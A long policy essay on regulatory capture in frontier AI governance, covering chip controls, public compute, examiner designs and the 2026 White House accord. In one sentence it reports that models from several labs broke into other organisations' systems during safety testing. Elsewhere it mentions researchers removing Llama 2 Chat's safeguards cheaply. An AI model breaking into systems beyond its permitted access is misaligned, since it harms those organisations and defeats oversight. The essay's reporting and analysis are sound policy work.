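Ending early access worked better in Britain than lists and promises of confidentiality. The statisticians could end it with little harm because ministers lost only some time to prepare. Ending early access to AI models would leave known flaws open to attack, so the British remedy suits early access that is merely convenient, such as a preview for a company that wants to plan its products.

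### Does Gold Eagle compensate outsiders?

The federal clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, could in principle share the benefits of early access with everyone else. The White House launched it on 14 July under the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Gold Eagle collects reports of security flaws, removes duplicates, checks which are real and helps get the worst ones patched. Officials said engineers from industry and government would do this work together, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

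The excluded bank would benefit from getting patches for shared software sooner. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that informing people about a flaw and what to do about it is an important job for the government. But much of a bank's software is its own, and a patch for a common operating system won't fix flaws in that software. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) found it unclear how private companies would join the clearinghouse or how the government would protect the information they shared.

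Gold Eagle also has limited capacity. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in reporting software flaws, warned that the Carnegie Mellon University group handling its reports had too few analysts. She expected most researchers to keep reporting flaws directly to the people who maintain the software, and feared that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. Alex Stamos thought the private sector was already doing the job well, although he works for a company that sells security software. Since 17 November, reports to CISA have had to go through a newer platform, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. The platform may help with the volume but doesn't add analysts.

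Companies' legal protection was also uncertain. A 2015 law protects them from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A White House official had said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. Small companies would be especially likely to stay away if they needed a lawyer to work out whether taking part was safe.

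Gold Eagle offers almost nothing to the excluded software company, since it neither gives the company a model nor delays its rivals' start. It could even widen the gap if partners' engineers learned about flaws in common software before other companies did. If CNBC's sources were right that the clearinghouse would also approve partners, the same officials would choose who gets the advantage and decide how to compensate everyone else.

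A captured regulator would have little reason to oppose Gold Eagle, because the firms it protects could keep their early access. It would have more reason to oppose Moussouris's proposal to record a baseline now and measure results against it. If officials published how long patches took to reach both small and large organisations, outsiders could check whether they were getting any compensation.

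## Does open access to chips and computing power show good faith?

A company that officials leave off a list of early users could in principle train a model of its own, but only if it can get enough chips. For that reason, some critics of AI regulation see open access to hardware as a safeguard against capture. "Open access" can mean any of three things:

- Anyone may buy AI chips, or rent time on them, without a licence.
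- The government pays for compute that researchers and small firms can use.
- Chip designers publish their designs for others to copy.

The argument about capture depends on the freedom to buy and rent chips, because officials can't refuse a newcomer a chip licence if no such licence exists. Public compute helps people who are allowed to buy chips but can't afford them. Published designs help least, since somebody still has to make the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020. TSMC relies on machines that only ASML makes.

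### How open hardware could limit capture

Stigler thought control over the entry of rivals was one of the main things an industry would want from the state. A chip licence would be a powerful form of that control, and a regulator that leaves hardware open gives up that power. A newcomer that is refused chips never has a model to show, so nobody can tell what the public has lost. If officials can only block releases, the newcomer can still train a model, show it to outside experts and attract customers who will complain about a refusal.

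A government that allows open access to chips and computing power may still have other ways to keep rivals out. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled routes, not the sale of aircraft, so an airline could own a fleet and still have no right to fly it between states. An AI developer with plenty of chips would be in the same position if officials blocked all its releases.

Some large companies also want open access to hardware. Nvidia has over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the kind most AI developers use, according to Sastry and colleagues. A regulator captured by Nvidia would let it sell to anyone, and would meet the open-access condition because it was captured.

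### Why an honest regulator might control chips

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power, so officials can find the data centres. They can also count the chips and measure their speed. The owner of a chip can cut off a user, whereas nobody can recall an algorithm once people have copied it. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Because few companies make advanced chips, officials can control the supply by supervising only those companies.

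Several of the paper's authors, including the first, worked at OpenAI, which could benefit from barriers to entry. But the paper acknowledges that corporations might use government control of compute for regulatory capture. It recommends that officials exempt small-scale computing, review their thresholds at least yearly and allow challenges in court. It also concedes that compute controls, like the compute thresholds in AI laws, become less effective as developers learn to train capable models with fewer chips.

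### Howard's warning

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues against such controls. He starts from the claim that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than they can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. He concludes that a government that insists on safety will stop the public from using full models and offer them a restricted service instead. The companies that own the full models will then become far more powerful than everyone else, and a licensing board will decide who may join them.

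Howard also thinks limits on training compute are unenforceable because volunteers could link their gaming computers over the internet and train a model together. To stop them, a government would have to monitor every personal computer. He considers the controls both useless and dangerous because thieves and rich organisations would get full models anyway, while law-abiding people would not. He would rather governments punish harmful uses and require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

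Sastry and colleagues answer the point about surveillance by estimating that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of advanced chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Officials can supervise these chips without monitoring anyone's laptop. Training a large model on scattered gaming computers was not feasible when they wrote, though they accept that this could change.

They also doubt that rules on use are enough. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so officials would struggle to find a criminal using a stolen copy. A computer virus designed with the model could then spread around the world. Howard had already argued that a model can't do harm until somebody uses it, so developing one can't be a harmful activity. That distinction between development and use looks weaker after 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that a model had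 broken into another organisation's systems during safety testing, which is part of development.

Howard's warning about the licensing board is more convincing. Companies that want to keep rivals out would have a strong reason to try to capture a body that decides who may have chips, and Sastry and colleagues agree that this risk is serious. They and Howard disagree mostly about whether unrestricted models are dangerous enough to justify that risk.

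### American chip controls in 2026

Export controls apply to foreign buyers, so they don't stop an American start-up from buying chips to use at home. The government has repeatedly changed how strict these controls are. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

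A year later the government eased its policy towards China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review. Under its conditions, a company can ship at most half as many units of a chip to China and Macau as it ships to customers for use in the United States. The recipient must also check the identity of anyone who wants to use the chips remotely.

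In November the government tightened the rules on renting chips. Chinese companies that could not import certain chips had been able to use them in other countries' data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. To comply, cloud companies need to find out who ultimately owns their customers. Biden's 2023 executive order had proposed broader identity checks, on any foreigner who rented enough compute to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

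The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,840. The limit therefore equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at 30 per cent of their top speed, those chips would take nearly three years to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A limit this low makes it harder for a Chinese developer to split a large job among several data centres, but it also affects companies that are far from the frontier.

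A published chip design gives so little access because the rule also requires factories to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip. The rule leaves some designers with fewer ways to prove otherwise.

### Who gains from the November rule?

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on to China. Qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, although the exporter must report the shipment. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that a qualifying American competitor can install in Malaysia without one.

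The exemption could be a favour to large American cloud companies, but there is also an honest explanation. American officials can more easily inspect and punish an American company. The exemption also doesn't depend on a company's size, so a start-up may qualify. As in *US-Shrimp*, the better evidence will come from how officials treat foreign applicants. If a Malaysian company tracks its chips as carefully as an American one and still can't get a licence, the concern about smuggling will look like an excuse.

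The industry has also lost business because of the rule. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule came out. Chip sellers and cloud companies are therefore unlikely to have asked for it. American AI developers may gain if their Chinese rivals have less compute, but limiting that compute is also the rule's stated security purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A company with influence only at the Commerce Department might not have been able to stop the rule.

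Weak enforcement may be a bigger reason to suspect capture. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Sastry and colleagues thought a data centre of the type that trained GPT-4 probably had a capacity of more than 0.1 gigawatts. If the SemiAnalysis estimate is even roughly right, chips are much harder to control in practice than in theory. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips that involved Nvidia. Officials might have gone easy on a powerful company, or they might have had too few investigators. Either way, open access to chips would be poor evidence of good faith if it resulted from officials failing to enforce their own rules.

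### Who owns the computing power?

Even where no licence is required, a new AI developer still has to obtain chips. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google holds about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* This concentration developed without the licensing board that Howard feared, so barriers to entry are not proof that a regulator created them.

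However, AI developers can use chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic both reached the frontier by renting compute, and they depend almost entirely on these large companies for it. Epoch AI also finds that the leading laboratories leave a lot of the world's AI compute to others, although their share may grow much larger within a few years. For now, a newcomer with enough money can probably rent the compute it needs, though it may have to rent from a competitor such as Google, which both sells cloud services and develops frontier models.

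### Could public compute support a frontier competitor?

Governments could help newcomers that can't afford enough computing power. The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the NAIRR pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in two and a half years. The UC CalCompute Coalition, a campaign group, puts the pilot's capacity at about 5,000 H100 chips.

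That is a lot for academic research but very little for a frontier developer. Suppose NAIRR turned away all 900 teams and used every chip to train one model. At 30 per cent of top speed, the chips would take about five months to match the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that researchers estimate went into GPT-4. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations would take more than two years. These estimates assume that the chips could work together as one system, but they belong to many different providers.

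Renting would be faster but expensive. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million. But at the price they used, $5.60 an hour for each H100, training a model like GPT-4 would cost about $105 million, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $520 million. If the price has since halved, the larger run would still cost about $260 million. The developer would also have to pay for staff, experiments, failed runs and the chips that serve its customers.

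Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the large cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital investment this year. Most American public budgets are smaller than that.

| Public programme | Budget | How long the cloud companies take to invest as much |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre, over five years | $35 million | 24 minutes |
| NSF regional AI hubs | $100 million | 1 hour 8 minutes |
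| Empire AI, New York's university consortium | $400 million | 4½ hours |
| Federal pledge for AI in science | $5 billion | 2.4 days |

The $35 million pays for running NAIRR and can't be used to buy infrastructure (GrantExec, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*). The NSF will start by spreading the $100 million across ten hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). The $5 billion pledge (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*) could pay for several large training runs, but the government intends it for science. If officials gave it all to one AI company instead, they would have to choose the company, which would create a new opportunity for favouritism.

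California's plan for a public cloud, CalCompute, is at an earlier stage. A consortium is supposed to send legislators a proposal by 1 January 2027, but the statute (reproduced by Counsel Stack) takes effect only if legislators fund it. The statute calls for a "fully owned and hosted" platform, which would make CalCompute more independent than NAIRR. By NSF's count, NAIRR relies on more than 25 private-sector partners, including major technology companies.

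Public compute could still reduce capture by giving regulators information that doesn't come from the industry. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Work like that easily fits a public budget, and it makes it harder for a company or a friendly agency to hide a weakness. But a captured regulator could also fund a small academic programme without threatening the market share of the companies it protects. Such a programme is therefore weak evidence of good faith, even if its research is useful.

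### A test of capture or a view about danger?

What we can infer from open access to chips depends on how dangerous we think that access is. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 45 per cent of captured regimes leave chips unlicensed. Someone who thinks wide access is fairly safe might expect 90 per cent of honest regimes to do the same. If that person starts from even odds, learning that a regime leaves chips unlicensed should raise their confidence that it is honest from 50 to 67 per cent. Someone who thinks wide access could be catastrophic might expect only 30 per cent of honest regimes to leave chips unlicensed, so the same policy should lower their confidence from 50 to 40 per cent.

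The open-access condition mainly reflects a view about danger. People who share Howard's view will see chip controls as a sign of capture, and people who agree with Sastry and colleagues will see them as a reasonable precaution, so neither group can persuade the other by pointing to the controls. Meeting the condition also reveals little about a government's good faith. American officials leave chips open to domestic companies but keep the framework for reviewing those companies' models secret.

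The details of a chip control are better evidence of a regulator's motives than whether the control exists. A regulator that wanted to protect established developers would set the limit low enough to catch domestic start-ups, exempt existing data centres and keep the right to refuse applications without giving reasons. One that feared catastrophic misuse would have no reason to exempt existing data centres, and could set the limit high enough to spare most small firms. Officials would show that they favoured established companies if they refused chips to a capable newcomer but let an established company with no better safeguards have the same chips.

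## Who should write the rules and check compliance?

Whether a rule reduces risk depends heavily on who writes it and who checks that companies follow it. If companies design a safety test so that all of them will pass, the public will gain little, even if the government publishes the test, applies it to every company and lets anyone buy chips.

### What the experts fear

Wei and colleagues carried out 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. In 15 of them, the experts named agenda-setting as an important way for AI companies to influence American policy. A company sets the agenda when it steers officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others, for example by promoting its own safety measures as the standard for everyone. The experts also named advocacy (such as lobbying and private meetings) in 13 interviews, influence over academics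 in 10, and the selective release of information in 9.

Most of the experts feared that this influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One thought AI developers had no reason to build barriers to entry because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. That reason is weaker now that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The other thought regulation would add little to the existing barriers when a training run costs a billion dollars, which is still a reasonable point.

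The interviews are better evidence of what worries informed people than of how much influence companies have. Ten of the 17 were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and only two were with current or former congressional staff. Wei and colleagues approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They also showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy before asking which ones mattered, and the list may have prompted some answers. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy at the time.

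### Counting signs of capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 news articles for instances of industry influence. The team listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to "ethics washing", and two researchers labelled each article independently. They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and cases in which companies broke existing laws or stretched their meaning. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape in 15.

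The total depends a lot on which articles the team read. Twenty-five came from a collection that team members had put together of articles about regulation and industry narratives. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the hand-picked articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. The labels also required a lot of judgement. The two researchers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion.

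Even a perfect count would not prove capture, which requires a policy that harms the public and that industry helped bring about. A company that ignores a privacy law may do serious harm without changing the law or its enforcement. We can't tell from a report of a lobbying visit whether the lobbyist succeeded, or whether the request was a bad one. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes. Their list is most useful as a guide to what investigators should look for.

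### Who brings evidence to regulators?

American agencies often invite public comments before they make a rule. A company could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else has the resources to check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 2,664 comments about AI sent to ten federal agencies. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different types of commenter.

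Businesses cited less than most other commenters. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Commenters of every type cited their own organisations' work, but 38 of the 779 commenters in that analysis accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

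Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But a company can influence an official without citing anything, for instance by describing test results that only it has. The study also doesn't show what officials did with the comments, and many of the proceedings have not led to a regulation.

Public comments are also among the most open ways to influence an agency. Officials spoke privately with selected companies about the 2026 framework for reviewing frontier models, and the public couldn't comment because it hadn't seen the document. A study of public comments would not detect any industry influence on that framework.

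### Why equal treatment misses weak rules

The interviews and the news study are mostly about corrosive capture, which treating developers equally does little to prevent. For example, some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. A higher threshold applies equally to every developer but may exempt models that someone ought to examine.

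Outsiders can detect this kind of weakness only if a regulator or examiner is willing to say that the threshold is too high. How free regulators and examiners are to say so depends on who pays for their work, who appoints them, who sets the thresholds and who can overrule their findings. The main proposals for governing frontier AI differ on all four.

### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit that supervises stockbrokers. The firms FINRA regulates pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that laboratories would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before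 release. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* adds that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

According to SiliconANGLE, Hassabis wants the private sector to supply most of the computing infrastructure and technical talent. This is a bigger problem with the plan than industry funding, because a law could make the fees compulsory and stop companies from withholding them after a bad result. If examiners borrow Google's chips and engineers to test Google's model, Google can influence the test even if it can't withhold its fees. Examiners who expect to return to a lab also have reason to stay on good terms with it.

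Hassabis would give control to a board of independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The open-source members would probably object to a rule that protected closed models from competition, but they would have less reason to object to a lax rule, since it would also benefit their own models. The experts' independence would depend on who appointed them. FINRA's member firms elect some of its governors, and a similar arrangement for AI would let the laboratories help choose their own supervisors.

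The heads of several technology companies, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's plan, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Their support doesn't show the body would be weak, since honest companies might also want a competent examiner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA within days of Hassabis's essay, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent involved.

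### Government examiners

A government that employs its own examiners depends less on the companies. The United States has some at CAISI, which taxpayers fund and the Commerce Department controls. Under Executive Order 14409, however, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and no law stops the White House from interfering with CAISI findings it dislikes.

CAISI is not fully independent of industry either. The staff and computing power that Anthropic promised during the Fable 5 negotiations may have been the quickest way to improve the government's tests, but they gave officials a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The stop-work order that covered most of the Fable 5 affair points to a more serious weakness, which is that politicians who object to an examiner's work can prevent it even when the examiner is free of industry influence.

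### Private verifiers, but not yet

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which led the campaign to publish the federal framework, wants to start with government examiners and bring in private ones later. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that have trained or begun to train a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would write a safety framework that states, for example, which test results would make the developer stop or add safeguards. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks.

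Examiners would check whether a developer was following its framework and judge whether the framework was good enough. ARI would eventually let private organisations help check compliance, because the government may not have enough staff to examine every developer continuously. ARI would never let them take over judging the frameworks, because how much safety is enough is a question of public policy.

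The change would happen in three phases, separately for each type of risk:

- At first, the government carries out every examination.
- Once private organisations have the capacity, each developer also hires one that the government has accredited.
- In a mature market, two private organisations examine each developer. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

The government would keep doing some examinations itself, to check private examiners' work and maintain its own expertise. Developers would pay their examiners through a fund run by the regulator. ARI would also limit how much of an examiner's revenue could come from one developer, require developers to change examiners periodically, and restrict staff moves between examiners and developers.

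ARI wants private organisations to wait until there is a market that can resist capture. This is sensible, but its proposed test for moving between phases is whether enough accredited capacity exists, and ten well-staffed firms could all be afraid of losing the same client. The official who certifies the market, perhaps the commerce secretary, should also have to show that the firms are independent. One good sign would be a firm that had reported serious failures at a large developer and still had enough business to survive.

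The limit on revenue from any one developer is hard to apply. An examiner that worked only for six frontier developers, and earned the same amount from each, would get about 17 per cent of its revenue from each one. It could meet a limit of 10 per cent only if it also had customers outside frontier AI. A strict limit might therefore leave the work to large consulting firms, which may want to sell the same developers other services.

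ARI's best protection against weak rules is a ban on lowering safety margins. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if researchers found a better method, but could not expose the public to more risk than the previous standards allowed. An industry that captured the regulator later would struggle to undo earlier rules. But the ban would also give industry a strong reason to fight for low initial standards, and would make it hard for an honest regulator to correct a standard it had mistakenly set too high.

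ARI would also limit what officials can do in an emergency. An order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To get the extension, the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this rule, the Fable 5 order of Friday 12 June would have expired on Monday evening unless officials had gone to court.

### Ball's private governance

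Dean Ball, the policy writer who later commented on the Fable 5 affair, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government license private bodies to write safety standards and audit the developers that choose to follow them. A certified developer would get a safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection for conduct such as recklessness or deceit. The government could withdraw a private body's licence for ignoring violations.

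Letting developers choose among several licensed bodies reduces the danger that one official will hold up a company out of spite. Specialist organisations might also update their standards faster than an agency can. But the same choice gives the bodies a reason to be lenient. If one certifies a developer after a light audit and another demands six months of extra work for the same legal protection, the lenient one will probably attract more clients.

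The threat of losing a licence deters light audits only if the government can tell them from good ones, which requires much of the expertise that the plan was meant to supply. The safe harbour also makes mistakes more serious, because someone harmed by a badly audited model might be unable to sue its developer. ARI rejects such protection for developers. It would give private examiners limited protection while the government was examining the same risks, but not once the public depended mainly on the examiners' work.

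| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the examiners | Who sets the thresholds | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The industry | The body, under a board of experts and open-source representatives | The body | A federal overseer |
| CAISI | Taxpayers | The Commerce Department | The National Security Agency, for covered models | The White House |
| ARI's first phase | The government | The government | A regulator sets the minimum | The regulator and the courts |
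| ARI's last phase | Developers, through a common fund | The developer picks one and the government assigns another | A regulator sets the minimum | The regulator and the courts |
| Ball's private governance | Developers | Developers, from a list of licensed bodies | The private bodies | The government, by withdrawing a licence |

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The arrangement the United States adopted in September relies on companies more than any of these designs does. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of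 xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The text is one page, with a second page for the signatures.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models promised four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
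- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to Basu, Amodei described it as only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety.

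The accord contained no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in December. Stan (2026) sets them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
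| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is complying |

The deadline for hiring an auditor comes a month before the deadline for writing the standards, so a company may hire an auditor before it has written the standards the auditor is supposed to check. If the auditor helps write them, it will later be judging its own work. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

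The lack of penalties is a weakness in two ways. A company that breaks its promises may face no consequences. Officials also have other ways to hurt a company, as Anthropic found in June, and they could use a missed deadline as an excuse to punish one they dislike while ignoring the same failure by others. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. One of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the risk assessment that a judge rejected in Anthropic's case. Another is Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sometimes punish companies for breaking public promises.

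The accord fits the experts' fear of weak regulation, but it doesn't prove capture. Trump had resisted new safety rules himself, so the companies may not have needed to persuade him, and the alternative might have been no auditors at all. The companies' regular meetings deserve more attention, because the accord says governments might eventually turn its measures into law. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees warned that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, which would cost them little and force competitors to match it. Smaller developers did not sign the accord, and it gives them no place at the meetings.

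### Can a company hire an independent auditor?

Suppose an auditor charges an AI company $5 million a year and expects to keep the contract for five years. If the company dropped the auditor over a critical report, the auditor would lose $25 million in expected revenue. If a regulator had assigned the auditor for a fixed term and paid it from a common fund, the same report would not reduce its revenue.

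Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, provide some evidence that it matters who pays the evaluator. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings until 1974, when it also began to charge issuers. Its ratings then rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds that promised larger fees or came from weaker borrowers. The study doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, but a change in how Standard & Poor's assessed risk would have been unlikely to raise only those ratings.

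An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence, though it concerned pollution. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Under the normal system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. Under the new system, they were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result supports the whole package more than any single part.

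Companies still pay the firms that audit their accounts. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress let companies keep paying their auditors but added safeguards. Since 2002, listed companies have had to leave the hiring of their auditors to a committee of independent directors, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors' work. ARI's proposed regulator would supervise private AI examiners in a similar way.

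The White House accord copies financial auditing's committee of directors but not its inspectors. Directors are also less independent at some companies than at others. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes and could replace a director who caused trouble. Financial auditors at least work to accounting standards that their clients didn't write, and investors can read their opinions. The accord doesn't require a company to publish what its AI auditor finds.

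Auditors have some reason to be honest, because a certificate is worth less if it comes from a firm known for lenient audits. That pressure came too late in Enron's case, and it will be weak in AI if only the client reads the report. Even if an AI company hires an honest auditor, outsiders have little reason to rely on the result unless someone else can inspect the work and the auditor can report bad news without losing its income.

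### Is independence from industry a sign of good faith?

Giving real power to examiners whom companies can't choose, pay directly or dismiss is fairly strong evidence against capture. An honest regulator gives up little by empowering them, but a captured one would risk having its weak rules exposed. Independence is therefore better evidence than equal treatment on the kind of capture that the experts fear most.

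A lack of independence is weaker evidence of bad faith, because the companies have much of the expertise and most of the computing power. An honest government that needed to test a dangerous model next month might have to borrow both, although it should also start hiring its own specialists. Calling an auditor "independent" is almost no evidence that it is, since all six signatories could describe the auditors they hire that way.

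An agency that is independent of industry can still play favourites. It could punish a laboratory on the president's orders, and a director whom the president can dismiss may fear the White House more than Google. To protect against pressure from both industry and the president, a regime needs examiners appointed by different people. ARI's last phase would provide them, because an examiner chosen by the developer and one chosen by the government would study the same company. It would suggest industry influence if the developers' examiners were regularly more lenient, and a grudge if the government's examiners were unusually harsh towards one company that the president had attacked. The public could make these comparisons only if the regulator published both sets of results.

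## Do existing and proposed laws meet the conditions?

The American review of frontier models is based on an executive order and an unpublished framework. Legislatures, by contrast, have to publish their laws, so anyone can check who may restrict a model, on what grounds, and who can object.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. China requires companies to register chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public. Members of the US House of Representatives have written the Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

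| Regime | Status | Public standards | How a developer can challenge a restriction | Who is covered | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 in practice | In use | No | No published procedure | Models above a secret threshold | National Security Agency, CAISI |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes | Hearing at the Commission, then EU courts | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the Commission | The Commission |
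| SB 53 (California) | In force | Developers publish their own | The state can't block a release and must sue to fine | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | State attorney general |
| RAISE Act (New York) | From January 2027 | Developers publish their own | As in California | As in California | A new state office and the attorney general |
| Chinese registration | In force | Mostly | General administrative appeals and courts | Services offered to the public | Cyberspace Administration |
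| Great American AI Act | Draft | Developers publish their own | CAISI gets no power to block a release | Models above 10²⁶ operations, if revenue exceeds $50 million | Private verifiers, CAISI |
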